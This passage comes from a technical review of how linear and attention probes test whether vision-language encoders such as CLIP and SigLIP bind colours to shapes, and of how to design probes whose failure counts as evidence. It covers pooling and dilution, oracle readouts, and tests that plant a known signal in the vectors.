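| Vectors of other objects | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Linear probes identify both objects in 60% of captions and 71% of images even when the encoders have random weights and have learned nothing about colours or shapes. The small number of objects may explain this. The captions use 400 possible objects, such as "red cube", and the vectors have 512 numbers. If scene vectors are sums of 400 linearly independent object vectors, then for each object there is a linear probe that outputs exactly 1 when the object is present and 0 when it is absent. Random vectors of this size are almost always linearly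 independent. A successful probe on a small vocabulary of objects can therefore show that the pairing is present without showing that the encoder has learned anything about binding.

The collapse in the third row follows almost automatically from how Uselis and colleagues computed the object vectors, though they conclude from it that these vectors are responsible for recognising objects. Subtracting averages leaves a remainder whose mean is about the same for every object, provided that each object appears with a similar mix of partners. If these means are equal, no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, by the same convexity argument as for text-image agreement. The same collapse occurs with the untrained encoders.

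The control in the fourth row is flawed because it assigns each object the vector of another object, chosen at random once and then kept fixed. The experimenters therefore still subtract something that depends on which objects are present, and this adds a clue to the answer to the resulting vector. That would explain why the untrained text encoder's score rises from 0.60 to 0.93. Drawing new random objects for each scene would avoid the problem.

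### Unseen pairs of colour and shape

An embedding can pass all the probing tests described so far with a separate code for each pair, such as "red cube" or "blue cube". A rule that also works for new pairs is a stronger form of binding. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, 2022) tested for such a rule by withholding some pairs completely, so that no training scene contained, for example, a brown cube. This test does not work for the single-object probes, because the probe for cubes would have no training examples of the class "brown".

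When Koishigarina and colleagues trained the matrix on these data, it scored 1.29%. After they redistributed the scenes so that every pair occurred in training, it scored 94.3%. Retraining CLIP's own weights on the original split had given only 0.25%. Guessing among a few captions would score much higher, so these near-zero scores suggest a systematic bias toward pairs that occurred in training. Because the retrained encoders also failed, the matrix's low score on that split does not show that the frozen vectors lacked something that retraining supplies.

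A possible explanation, from Uselis and colleagues, is that CLIP's function from concepts to scene vectors is too complex for the text and image encoders to arrive at the same one. Their evidence is a failed attempt to learn that function. They trained small neural networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of its colours and shapes, then tested them on scenes made only of objects absent from training. Linear probes trained on real CLIP vectors identified the individual concepts in the predicted vectors almost perfectly, but they identified the objects in at most 17% of image vectors and 21% of text vectors. Two methods based on decision trees did no better.

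This inference is better supported than most because Uselis and colleagues tried hidden layers of 64 to 4,096 units and several learning rates, and reported the setting with the best test score, which favours the networks. As a positive control, they also trained new dual encoders, with about 20 million parameters per encoder, on artificial scenes. Once the training data covered enough of the possible objects (about half when there were 400, and about 40% when there were 125,000), these models could recognise objects they had never seen. The same prediction method worked on these models' vectors, even with small networks. A simple formula that adds a vector for each concept and one product of vectors for all the concepts in the scene also fitted the vectors well. On CLIP, that formula recovered the concepts but almost none of the objects.

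The control shows that the method can detect a simple rule, but its conditions are easier than CLIP's in at least two ways. First, the new encoders were trained with swapped attributes as wrong answers, so the pair terms may form a much larger part of their vectors. In CLIP those terms are small, so predicting them barely reduces the squared error that the network minimises. Second, CLEVR has only 24 coloured shapes, from which a network can hardly learn a general rule, although the caption data have 400, as many as one of the controls. A closer control would shrink the pair terms in the new encoders' vectors to CLIP's proportions and test whether the method still works.

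Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that complexity here is relative to the chosen approximators. Their result supports the claim that these approximators cannot learn CLIP's rule from lists of concepts. A rule could still be simple in terms of the features CLIP computes from words and pixels. It is therefore still open whether CLIP's vectors contain a reusable rule for binding, though there is no serious doubt that they contain the pairings in simple scenes.

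### Limits on dual encoders

A dual encoder compares an image with a text using a single similarity between two vectors, and perhaps no such design can bind attributes to objects. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) claim to prove this. They require, for instance, that an image of two objects be more similar to the name of either object than to the name of an absent one. They argue that no arrangement of vectors can meet such basic requirements and also correctly represent attribute binding, spatial relations or negation.

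Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, replies that retrieval with binding is possible under a closely related set of requirements. Vectors of $N$ numbers can meet these requirements for scenes of up to $N/2$ objects, which is 256 for a CLIP model with 512 numbers. The vectors for single-object names lie on a curve chosen so that a flat boundary can separate any group of up to $N/2$ of them from the rest. The image vector points towards the name vectors of the objects present. The full caption gets the same vector as the image, so their similarity is exactly 1, and every other caption, including the swapped one, scores lower.

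The two results differ because Kang and colleagues start from the requirement that present objects outrank absent ones, but then consider only the vector that maximises the total similarity to present objects minus the total similarity to absent ones. That vector is a sum of single-object vectors, but many other vectors satisfy the original requirement. Kang and colleagues also want images of the same object with different attributes to stay close together. Lo's construction does not settle whether an arrangement can satisfy that condition too, and the problem remains open.

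Lo then asks which extra assumptions would limit binding. If the text encoder ignores word order, the margin $M$ is always zero. More generally, since the image vector has norm 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|M|\ \le\ \|t-t'\|$$

For the larger CLIP, the average distance between a caption and its swapped version was 0.293, or a cosine similarity of about 0.96. The text vectors are close but clearly different, which shows without any probe that this encoder does not produce a pure bag of words. The distance alone does not prove binding, because reordering the words without changing the meaning could also move the vector.

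Keeping captions with the same words close together also limits the distance between them. Suppose both captions have a cosine similarity of at least $1-\delta$ with a neutral text that lists the objects and colours without pairing them. Each then lies within $\sqrt{2\delta}$ of the neutral vector, so they are at most $2\sqrt{2\delta}$ apart. In 18 text encoders, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP, the actual distance was on average only 25% to 35% of this maximum. The need to keep similar captions together therefore does not explain why the distance is so small in these models.

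Nested descriptions may face a stricter limit. Lo studies recursive codes, which build a phrase's vector from the vectors of its parts, level by level. If each phrase has $b$ parts, swapping two of the innermost parts of a structure with $D$ levels changes the cosine similarity by about $2b^{-D}$. With two parts per phrase and 512-dimensional vectors, the change becomes too small to distinguish from noise after two to four levels. The limit applies only to these recursive codes, and the finite-dimensional version of the proof relies on an estimate that Lo has not proved.

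For ordinary two-object captions, the training objective is a more likely cause. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the wrong caption in a training comparison contains the same words as the right one. Take any scoring rule $S$, and let $\bar S$ be the version that gives all captions with the same words their average score. When the wrong caption has the same words, $\bar S$ cannot choose and has a loss of $\ln 2$. In all other comparisons it does almost as well as $S$, which leads to

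$$L(\bar S)-L(S)\ \le\ \pi\ln 2+e^{-(\Delta-2R)}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the smallest margin by which a correct caption outscores captions with different words, and $R$ is the largest difference in score between captions with the same words. If $\pi$ is one in a million and the last term is negligible, binding can lower the loss by at most 0.0000007 nats. The theorem covers comparisons with a single wrong caption, whereas CLIP compares each image with 32,767 wrong captions at once. At the same rate, about 3% of images would be compared with a wrong caption that has the same words, so binding could lower the loss considerably more, though Lo leaves that case open.

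The experiments with the learned matrix fit this account. On CLEVR, the matrix reached an accuracy of 0.95 even when trained without deliberately swapped captions among the wrong answers, probably because a dataset with so few combinations produces such captions by chance. MS-COCO captions are far more varied, and the matrix raised accuracy on the attribute test by only 0.01 when trained without swapped captions, compared with 0.06 when trained with them.

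## One pooled vector or all the image tokens

The binding experiments on CLIP use one pooled vector per image, but CLIP's image encoder also computes hundreds of patch tokens. "The embedding" can mean either, so a failed probe on the pooled vector may be weak evidence about what information the tokens contain.

Pooling can destroy information. If each object's token were only the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, swapping the colours of a red square and a blue circle would change the tokens but not their average. No decoder could then recover which colour belonged to which shape from the average, but a probe that received the tokens separately could.

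Pooling can also preserve information but make it hard for a probe to recover. A small object, for example, may shift the average only slightly, while the rest of the image shifts it a lot.

### Four readouts of the same tokens

Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, kept a SigLIP image encoder frozen and changed only the readout. The encoder turns a 384-by-384-pixel image into 729 patch tokens of 1,152 numbers each. They compared four ways of reducing these tokens to one vector:

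- the average of all 729 tokens
- SigLIP's own pooled vector, or summary vector, which is a weighted average whose weights SigLIP learned while training to match images with texts
- a new weighted average (the "foveated" readout), whose weights come from a query vector trained on the probing task, with no information about where the target is
- an oracle, which averages only the tokens that overlap the target.

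In the main task, each image showed one target among 10 to 50 other objects on a white background. The target was a circle or an upright triangle in red, yellow or purple, and the probe classified it by colour and shape, which gives six classes. Some of the other objects shared the target's shape or colour, but only the target combined one of the two shapes with one of the three colours. Each readout had its own probe, with one hidden layer, trained on 6,000 images. When the target appeared alone, all four readouts scored at least 99.6%.

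For crowded images, the main measure was paired accuracy. Each test image had up to five edited versions, in which the target swapped its colour, its shape or both with other objects. The edit changed the correct answer but not the number of objects of each colour or each shape. A pair counted as correct only if the probe was right about both the original and the edited image, so uniform guessing would score $1/6^2$, or 2.8%.

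| Readout | Colour and shape | Shape only | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 3.5% | 58.9% | 4.3% |
| Summary vector | 3.2% | 53.6% | 3.8% |
| Learned attention | 93.5% | 93.7% | 17.0% |
| Oracle region | 99.3% | 97.9% | 33.0% |
| Uniform guessing | 2.8% | 25.0% | 1.0% |

The second column comes from a task in which all objects were black and the probe only had to classify the target as a circle or a triangle. The ordering was the same for CLIP and SigLIP 2. On the main task, their pooled vectors reached at most 8.7%, while learned attention reached at least 97.5%. On the shape-only task, the pooled vectors reached at most 70.9% and learned attention at least 97.3%. In the DINOv2 experiments described earlier, an attention probe on the patch tokens also did much better than any probe on the summary token.

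A simple readout can therefore find the target's colour and shape in the tokens. But the raw pixels at the target's position also show its colour and shape, so this result may owe little to SigLIP's training. Running the same readouts on an untrained encoder would show how much the training contributes.

### Two questions about one photograph

Each photograph contains two objects of the same kind but different colours, such as a brown animal above a white one. The probe receives a vector for the question as well as the image, and must give the colour of both objects. A probe given only the questions scored 2.3%, so the pooled vectors added little.

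Part of this failure may come from the classifier. A linear probe adds an image score to a question score, so the image favours the same colours whichever object the question is about. With linear probes, SigLIP's pooled vectors scored 1.8%, below the 2.8% for questions alone. A hidden layer can learn some interaction between question and image, but the attention readout has one built in because the question determines each token's weight. A bilinear probe on the pooled vector and the question would be a fairer comparison.

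The oracle's 33.0% is also hard to interpret because the main text describes averaging the original tokens inside the target's box, while the appendix describes cropping the box from the photograph and stretching it to full size. If the appendix is right, the score measures what SigLIP can do with an enlarged object, not what information the original tokens contain. This problem does not affect the 17.0% for learned attention, which concentrated its weights on the equivalent of about five of the 729 tokens.

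### How averaging dilutes a local signal

Michalkiewicz and colleagues explain the low scores by dilution. Suppose that an edit changes $M$ of the $N$ tokens and leaves the others as they were. If $\Delta x_i$ is the change in token $i$ and $\overline{\Delta x}$ is the mean change over the $M$ affected tokens, the average moves by

$$\Delta z=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta x_i=\frac{M}{N}\,\overline{\Delta x}$$

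and the squared size of this movement is

$$\|\Delta z\|^2=\left(\frac MN\right)^2\|\overline{\Delta x}\|^2$$

The targets in the main task are about 28 pixels wide and SigLIP's patches are 14 pixels wide, so a target has the area of about four patches. With $M=4$ target tokens out of $N=729$, the average moves by 0.55% of the target tokens' mean change, and the squared signal shrinks to 0.003% of its original size. If a readout instead gives the four target tokens 90% of the total weight, spread equally, the vector moves by 90% of their mean change, 164 times as far.

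Shrinkage alone does no harm, because a probe can compensate with larger weights. It matters only relative to the other variation in the vector. Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, analyse a simple case. Every token contains independent normal noise with standard deviation 1 in each direction, and in half of the images $M$ of the $N$ tokens also contain a signal of strength $\theta$ in a fixed direction. Averaging shrinks the signal to $\theta M/N$ but the noise only to $1/\sqrt N$, so their ratio is

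$$r=\frac{\theta M}{\sqrt N}$$

The best linear probe on the average then has accuracy $\Phi(r/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For $\theta=5$, $M=4$ and $N=729$, the ratio $r$ is 0.74 and the accuracy is 64%. An oracle that averages only the four signal tokens has a ratio of $\theta\sqrt M=10$ and makes almost no errors.

Barnfield and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of signal tokens, a linear probe on the average of $N$ tokens needs a signal that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt N$ to avoid errors as $N$ increases. An attention readout can avoid them with a signal slightly above $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. For 729 tokens, these expressions are 27 and 3.6, but the theorem applies in the limit of many tokens and assumes optimal attention weights.

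### The nuisance-to-signal ratio

Michalkiewicz and colleagues measure the same problem directly on the vectors, without a probe. They first standardise each of the $d$ coordinates, and write $\tilde z(I)$ for the result for image $I$. The signal $S$ is the mean squared change when an edit turns $I$ into an image $I'$ with a different label:

$$S=\mathbb E\left[\frac1d\|\tilde z(I')-\tilde z(I)\|^2\right]$$

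The nuisance $V$ is the variance within a group $G$ of images that share a target but have different surroundings, averaged over coordinates and groups:

$$V=\mathbb E_G\left[\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\mathrm{Var}_{I\in G}\,\tilde z_j(I)\right]$$

The nuisance-to-signal ratio is $V/S$, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The table gives this ratio for the main task and ordinary accuracy on the unedited test images.

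| Readout | Accuracy, 10–19 other objects | Accuracy, 40 or more | Ratio, 10–19 | Ratio, 40 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 65.7% | 44.8% | 6.97 | 15.40 |
| Summary vector | 61.9% | 42.2% | 7.10 | 14.96 |
| Learned attention | 99.1% | 96.0% | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Oracle region | 99.8% | 99.1% | 0.29 | 0.40 |

Two independent draws from a distribution with variance $V$ have a mean squared difference of $2V$, so a ratio of 7 means that replacing the surroundings moves the vector 14 times as far, in squared distance, as changing the target.

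A probe can succeed even when the ratio is high, because the ratio averages over all coordinates and a probe can rely on a few. Suppose that one of 1,152 standardised coordinates is 1 for one label and −1 for the other, and the rest depend only on the surroundings. A linear probe would make no errors, yet the ratio would be about 288.

### What the near-chance score shows

Probes on the pooled vectors had a paired accuracy close to 2.8%, but their ordinary accuracy was between 42% and 66%. That is well above the 16.7% expected by chance, so the pooled vectors clearly hold information about the label.

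Most of this accuracy probably came from counting colours and shapes across the whole scene. Each image contains two to four objects of the target's shape, including the target, and one to three of the other possible target shape. Picking the more common of the two shapes, and guessing when they tie, gives the right shape in 78% of images. With one, two or three extra objects of the target's shape, this rule is right 50%, 83% and 100% of the time. The probe on the average, which also had to get the colour right, scored 38.2%, 59.2% and 66.6% in the same three cases. Michalkiewicz and colleagues also conclude that the pooled probes rely on totals for the whole scene.

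A rule based only on totals has a paired accuracy of exactly zero, because the edits change the correct answer but not the totals, so the rule gives the same answer for both images. The comparison with 2.8% is therefore a little misleading. A score near 3% shows that the trained probes hardly ever responded correctly to the edit, but training did little to encourage this, because totals predicted the label well in the training images.

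The edits also make the signal in the average weaker than the dilution formula suggests. When the target swaps colours with another object, the tokens for both objects change. To the extent that each token is a colour vector plus a shape vector, the two changes cancel in the average, as in the example of the red square and the blue circle.

The shape-only task supports this explanation. Its targets are about half as wide, so the dilution is more severe, but the edit changes only the target and nothing cancels. The pooled vectors got more than half of the pairs right. The task is also easier in other ways, since it has two classes and no objects chosen to resemble the target. Still, the result shows that a pooled vector can reflect a change to a very small part of an image.

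The shape-only task also produced a failure clearly caused by the probe. When the target appeared alone, the hidden-layer probe on SigLIP's average scored 49.2%, no better than chance, while a linear probe on the same vectors scored 86.8%. Both had been trained only on crowded images, and the hidden-layer probe evidently did not transfer to nearly empty ones.

The near-chance score therefore supports only the claim that probes trained on these images do not extract the target's pairing from the pooled vector. A fairer test would be to train probes on the edited images as well, using only scenes that have an edited version for each of the other five labels, so that totals would not help predict the label. If varied probes still failed with plenty of such data, the pairing would probably not be usable from the pooled vector.

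### Why the visual search test came out differently

In the visual search test by Koishigarina and colleagues, described earlier, linear probes on CLIP's pooled vectors detected a red sphere among up to 35 objects with over 80% accuracy. This test differs in several ways from the experiments with paired accuracies near 3%, so the results may not conflict.

The search task is simpler because the probe only has to detect whether the red sphere is present. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) designed the original version of the test in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*. Adding the sphere changes the totals for colour and shape, whereas the edits in the SigLIP study preserve them.

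The two studies' scores also measure different things. A yes-or-no probe with 80% accuracy on matched images with and without the target must get both images right in at least 60% of the pairs, so the metric alone cannot explain the gap. But the studies appear to conflict less when both are judged by ordinary accuracy, because SigLIP's pooled vectors also did much better than chance.

The encoder is unlikely to be the main reason. Michalkiewicz and colleagues also tested a large version of CLIP. A linear probe on its summary vector had a paired accuracy of 5.7%, and a probe with a hidden layer had 8.7%.

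How the probes were trained probably matters more. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a separate probe on 800 images for each number of objects, so no probe had to work across scenes of very different sizes. The SigLIP study trained a single probe on images with 10 to 50 distractors, in many more shapes and colours. The search test sets had only 100 images each, but the standard error at 80% accuracy is 4 percentage points, so 80% is far above chance.

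The task and the training data seem the most likely causes, but no single comparison isolates them. Editing the search images without changing the totals, then training on both the original and edited images, would show whether CLIP's pooled vectors hold the pairing or mainly the totals.

### When the oracle gives away the answer

An oracle readout is useful only if the choice of region does not reveal the label. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (Muthyala, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared summary vectors with region averages in five frozen encoders, including the medical image-text models BiomedCLIP and MedSigLIP. For real lesions, the AUC ranged from 0.56 to 0.86 with the summary vector and from 0.90 to 0.99 with the average of the tokens around the lesion.

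The comparison regions matched the lesions in size but came from random places in X-rays without that type of lesion, so the probe could have succeeded partly by recognising where in the chest lesions usually occur. In a test that did not depend on chosen regions, the summary vector of RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.85 for detecting large nodules and 0.61 for small ones, as expected if dilution occurs.

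A test with artificial blur gives stronger reason to suspect the region readout. Muthyala and colleagues blurred a 4-by-4-pixel square in images 1,024 pixels wide. The region readout detected the blur almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998 for BiomedCLIP, even though that model shrinks its input to 224 pixels, which makes the square less than one pixel wide. A network trained directly on the pixels around the square reached only 0.685. The tokens were probably selected differently in blurred and clean images, in a way that revealed the label. Choosing regions by the same rule and at matching positions in both classes would prevent this.

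### Choosing a readout

The readout should produce the vector that the claim is about. A claim about what an image search can use should be tested on the vector that the search system stores, because later stages of the system have no access to the tokens. A claim about what a language model can learn from an image should be tested on the patch tokens that the language model receives. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) points out that contrastive training supervises only the pooled vector, while language models and segmentation systems use the tokens.

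One readout is not enough to show that an encoder failed to capture a property. *WildFin* (2026), a study of fish behaviour, found that attention pooling worked better than averaging for nearly all encoders, but averaging worked much better for one. Averaging can be seen as attention with equal weights, as *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) notes, so the best attention readout should do at least as well. The exception must therefore have arisen because training did not find the best attention readout, not because the average held more information.

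Probes on individual patch tokens can also miss information that the model holds elsewhere. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) reports that probes on single tokens recognised the class very poorly in a model trained to classify images from its summary token. Tests should therefore always include the readout that the model was trained with.

| Pooled vector | Learned attention | Oracle region | What the negative result is about |
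|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | The pooled vector, as read by this probe family |
| Fails | Fails | Succeeds | The pooled vector and the learned selection of tokens |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The pooled vector and the tokens in the region, though other tokens may hold the property |
| Succeeds | Fails | Fails | The token readouts only |

"Pooled vector" can be ambiguous. For CLIP, Michalkiewicz and colleagues used vectors of 1,024 numbers, apparently taken before the projection into the shared space, while Koishigarina and colleagues compared images with texts using vectors of 768 numbers. Researchers who report a negative result should therefore name the encoder, the layer and the pooling method, and say whether the vector comes from before or after the projection. Others can then check a specific claim, such as "A linear probe did not recover the pairing from CLIP's projected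 image vector." The claim "CLIP does not encode the pairing" is too broad because it also covers tokens that the probe never received.

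## Designing a probe whose failure counts as evidence

A failed probe is weak evidence if the researcher looks for other causes only after seeing the score. Deciding beforehand what would count as failure, and showing that the same set-up succeeds when the property is present, makes the evidence much stronger.

### Stating the claim

The claim should name everything that could have caused the failure: the vectors and the readout that produced them, the probe family, the amount of training data and the smallest effect of interest. For caption length, the claim might be that linear and one-hidden-layer probes trained on 80,000 merged embeddings cannot distinguish long captions from short ones well enough to matter.

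The smallest effect of interest is the lowest accuracy that would matter. A team worried about privacy might care about an accuracy of 51%, while a search engineer may be indifferent to anything below 60%. Some threshold is necessary because every experiment will miss a sufficiently weak signal. A low score counts against an effect of that size only if the whole confidence interval lies below the threshold. An accuracy of 50.4% on 1,000 independent test examples has a 95% interval from 47.3% to 53.5%, which does not exclude 53%. With 10,000 examples, the interval runs from 49.4% to 51.4%, which excludes 53%.

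### Lower brackets

A lower bracket is the score the set-up gives when there is nothing to find, or nothing that training put there. The simplest one uses shuffled labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) permutes the training labels and leaves the vectors and test labels unchanged. This keeps the class sizes but breaks the link between vector and label. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how high a score can get by chance.

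In *Probing with Noise*, Klubička and Kelleher (2022) compared probes trained on sentence vectors with probes trained on random vectors, retraining each probe 50 times. One task was to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. The sentence vectors were plain averages of GloVe word vectors, which are the same in either word order. The probe correctly detected no word-order information, with an AUC of 0.502 against 0.499 for random vectors. The reported confidence intervals cover the randomness of training and noise but not the limited size of the test set, so they are somewhat too narrow.

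An untrained encoder, with the real one's architecture but random weights, often scores surprisingly well. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports in its title that probes can use an untrained encoder's vectors to tell where a brain scan was made. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of brain recordings, three of six models did at least as well with random weights as with trained ones on sleep stages, and three of six did on emotions. Scores from two random draws of the same encoder differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115, so one draw is not enough.

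An untrained encoder that scores well also serves as a positive control, because it shows that the probe can read the property from vectors of this size. If the trained encoder scores clearly lower, training has made the property harder to read. If the two score the same, the probe cannot show what training achieved. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reached this conclusion about probes of a network that designs molecules. For every chemical property, probes scored within 0.036 as well on the untrained network as on the trained one, although only the trained network could design good molecules.

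The strictest negative control is an encoder that cannot represent the property. A safe way to build one is to withhold the relevant input, for example by giving the encoder the same caption with every photograph. Training it on a task that ignores the property is not enough, because encoders whose training did not reward binding colours to shapes still retained some information about which colour went with which shape.

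### Upper brackets

An upper bracket shows that the property can be recovered from the same inputs with the same labels. One option is to fine-tune a copy of the encoder on the probing task. If the copy succeeds, the labels are sound and an encoder of this design can carry the property. Because fine-tuning changes the encoder, success does not show that the original vectors held the property. *un²CLIP* (2025) fine-tuned several CLIP models, which then distinguished more of the image pairs that the original CLIP confuses. The images must therefore contain the differences, but this result does not show whether the original vectors did.

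A fine-tuned model can also fail when the task is solvable and the image encoder supplies the needed information. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, tested whether CLIP could match photographs to captions that differ only in "left of" and "right of". Its accuracy was 49.0%, and fine-tuning with the image encoder frozen raised it only to 50.5%. LLaVA-1.5, a language model that receives the patch tokens of the same frozen image encoder, scored 96.6%. Someone who relied on the fine-tuned CLIP as an upper bracket would have blamed the task or the image encoder, so it helps to have at least two upper brackets of different kinds, such as a fine-tuned encoder and an oracle readout that averages only the relevant tokens.

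### Identical and nearly identical vectors

Some tests need no trained classifier. Take two inputs $x$ and $x'$ that differ only in the property, and suppose that the encoder $f$ gives them the same vector. Then for every decoder $g$,

$$f(x)=f(x')\ \Rightarrow\ g(f(x))=g(f(x'))$$

If two inputs with different correct answers have the same embedding, any decoder gives the same answer for both, so it is wrong about at least one. If this happens for a share $c$ of the test pairs, no decoder can be more than $1-c/2$ accurate on the individual inputs, which is 85% when 30% of the pairs collide. Such collisions prove that the information is missing, but only for the inputs tested. They are most likely when the encoder's design causes them. For instance, a text encoder that cuts captions off after a fixed number of tokens gives the same vector to two captions that differ only after the cut. Before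 comparing vectors, the researcher should embed the same input twice, because rounding can vary between runs and make equal vectors look different.

Vectors that are merely close are another matter. Without noise, some decoder can always separate two vectors that differ at all. With noise, there is a limit. Let $a$ and $b$ be two equally likely vectors at a distance $\delta$, and suppose that the decoder sees one of them with independent normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. The probability density of seeing $h$ is proportional to $e^{-\|h-a\|^2/2\sigma^2}$ if the original was $a$, and likewise for $b$, so the best guess is whichever is nearer. Only the noise along the line from $a$ to $b$ affects which one is nearer. This part of the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and it causes an error when it carries the vector past the midpoint, a distance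 of $\delta/2$. The highest possible accuracy is therefore

$$A^*=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With $\delta/\sigma=0.2$ the best decoder is right 54% of the time, and with $\delta/\sigma=2$ it is right 84% of the time. No decoder can do better, however complex.

Choosing $\sigma$ is difficult because a frozen encoder normally adds no noise. Rounding in storage is one source of noise. Two vectors of norm 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are $\sqrt{2(1-0.95)}\approx0.32$ apart. Storing each number as one of 256 levels between −1 and 1 causes errors with a standard deviation of about 0.0023, so $\delta/\sigma$ is about 140 and confusing the two vectors is practically impossible. Differences in the rest of the image or caption usually cause much more variation than rounding does.

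### The image pairs that CLIP nearly confuses

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched two large image collections for "CLIP-blind pairs", images whose cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, the encoder trained without captions. They wrote 300 simple questions about the differences between the images in 150 such pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% correctly. Most of the language models tested got both questions right for fewer than 25% of the pairs, the rate expected from guessing. Tong and colleagues inferred that CLIP's image encoder misses these details.

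The high similarity alone does not support that inference. By the calculation above, vectors with a similarity of 0.95 are easy to tell apart unless other variation is large. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) argues that two images with opposite labels may share so much other content that they should have similar vectors, and that the task is to find the direction in which the label varies.

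How a probe's test pairs are selected also affects what its failure shows. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (2023) collected 2,131,440 pairs of MS-COCO captions with wrongly similar CLIP vectors. These are about one in 89,000 of the roughly 190 billion pairs that the 616,767 captions form. A search through so many pairs will find near-collisions in almost any encoder.

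Tong and colleagues also built a version of the test for CLIP-type models, covering nine kinds of visual detail. Two versions of the original CLIP, for 224-pixel and 336-pixel images, matched 19.3% and 20.0% of the pairs correctly, and the best model matched 39.3%. Each kind has only 15 pairs, so one pair changes the score for that kind by 6.67 points, and *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) advises against interpreting the kinds separately. For example, the two CLIP models' orientation scores of 13.3% and 0.0% differ by two pairs.

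Li and colleagues showed that much of the supposedly missing detail was available. On the original 150 pairs, converted to captions, CLIP got 14.0% right. Three language models that use its frozen image encoder got 30.7%, 36.0% and 50.0%. They receive the image only as CLIP's patch tokens, so the information behind any answer they reliably get right must be in those tokens. The left-right result is even clearer because each caption in a pair has its own image, so a model that ignores the image gets exactly half of the answers right and no complete pairs. CLIP got 1.9% of the pairs right and LLaVA-1.5 got 93.2%.

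The near-collisions, however, concerned CLIP's summary token. When Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 that received only this token, it scored 44.2% on telling left from right, compared with 84.5% for a version trained the same way with all the patch tokens. They conclude that the detailed information is in the patch tokens. The comparison supports that, but the summary token's low score is another failed readout and doesn't show that the token lacks the information. They also turned LLaVA-1.5 into an encoder that compares single vectors by cosine similarity, as CLIP does. It scored 97.1% when the image prompt included the question and 49.5% without it. A single vector can evidently hold the distinction in a form that cosine similarity can use, if the prompt specifies which detail is relevant.

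### Planting a signal in the vectors

The most direct check on a probe that found nothing is to give it something to find. The researcher adds a known signal to the vectors, makes it gradually stronger and records when the probe begins to detect it:

1. Shuffle the labels, so that any real relation with the vectors disappears.
2. Choose a direction $w$ of length 1. Add $\tfrac{\delta}{2}w$ to the vectors of one class and subtract it from those of the other.
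3. Train, tune and score the probe exactly as in the real experiment.
4. Repeat with new shuffles and with larger values of $\delta$.

The detection limit is the smallest $\delta$ at which, say, 95% of the runs beat the threshold obtained from shuffled labels alone.

This limit can be far above what a perfect decoder would need, because a probe has to learn the direction from a finite sample. Suppose that the noise is the same in all $d$ coordinates and the probe uses the difference between the two class averages. With $n$ training examples in two equal classes, that difference has an expected squared error of $4d\sigma^2/n$, and the probe's accuracy is approximately

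$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{2\sigma}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+4d\sigma^2/(n\delta^2)}}\right)$$

When $\delta/\sigma=0.2$ and the vectors have 1,024 numbers, the probe's expected accuracy is 51.2% with 10,000 training examples and 52.6% with 80,000, although the best decoder reaches 54%. When $\delta/\sigma=2$, 10,000 examples are enough for 83%, close to the maximum of 84%.

The direction of the shift also matters, because real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. If their covariance matrix is $\Sigma$, the best accuracy for a shift of size $\delta$ along $w$ is $\Phi\big(\tfrac{\delta}{2}\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma^{-1}w}\big)$. A random direction nearly always includes some component along which the vectors hardly vary, and a probe can detect the signal there, which makes the set-up look more sensitive than it is. A realistic direction is better, such as the average difference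 between the text vectors of long and short captions.

Planting a constant shift tests only whether a probe can detect a linear signal. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* reran its linear probes as small neural networks, reasoning that if the networks did no better, the linear scores were not underestimates. That holds only if the networks would have found a nonlinear signal. To test this, the researcher can reverse the planted shift whenever some other coordinate is below its median. The shift then averages to zero within each class, so a linear probe can't detect it, but a probe with a hidden layer can. This gives a second detection limit, usually higher than the one for linear signals.

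*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) reports a complete planted-signal test, though on snapshots of small networks during training and not on text-image embeddings. Truong tested whether 15 measurements of a snapshot could be used to find a snapshot from another training run that would react the same way to a disturbance. The measurements seemed to improve the matching by 16.1%. But when Truong shuffled the part of them that simpler quantities, such as the loss, could not predict, 30% of the shuffled versions did at least as well.

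Truong then added a known signal to the measurements and reran the whole analysis at each strength. About 20% of the shuffled versions still matched the result when the signal was half a standard deviation, but only 1.6% did when it was one standard deviation. Adding a signal of this size to a measurement with a standard deviation of 1 raises the total standard deviation to about $\sqrt2$, and the signal's share of that is $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. On the same scale, the threshold was 0.710 and the real signal was 0.092.

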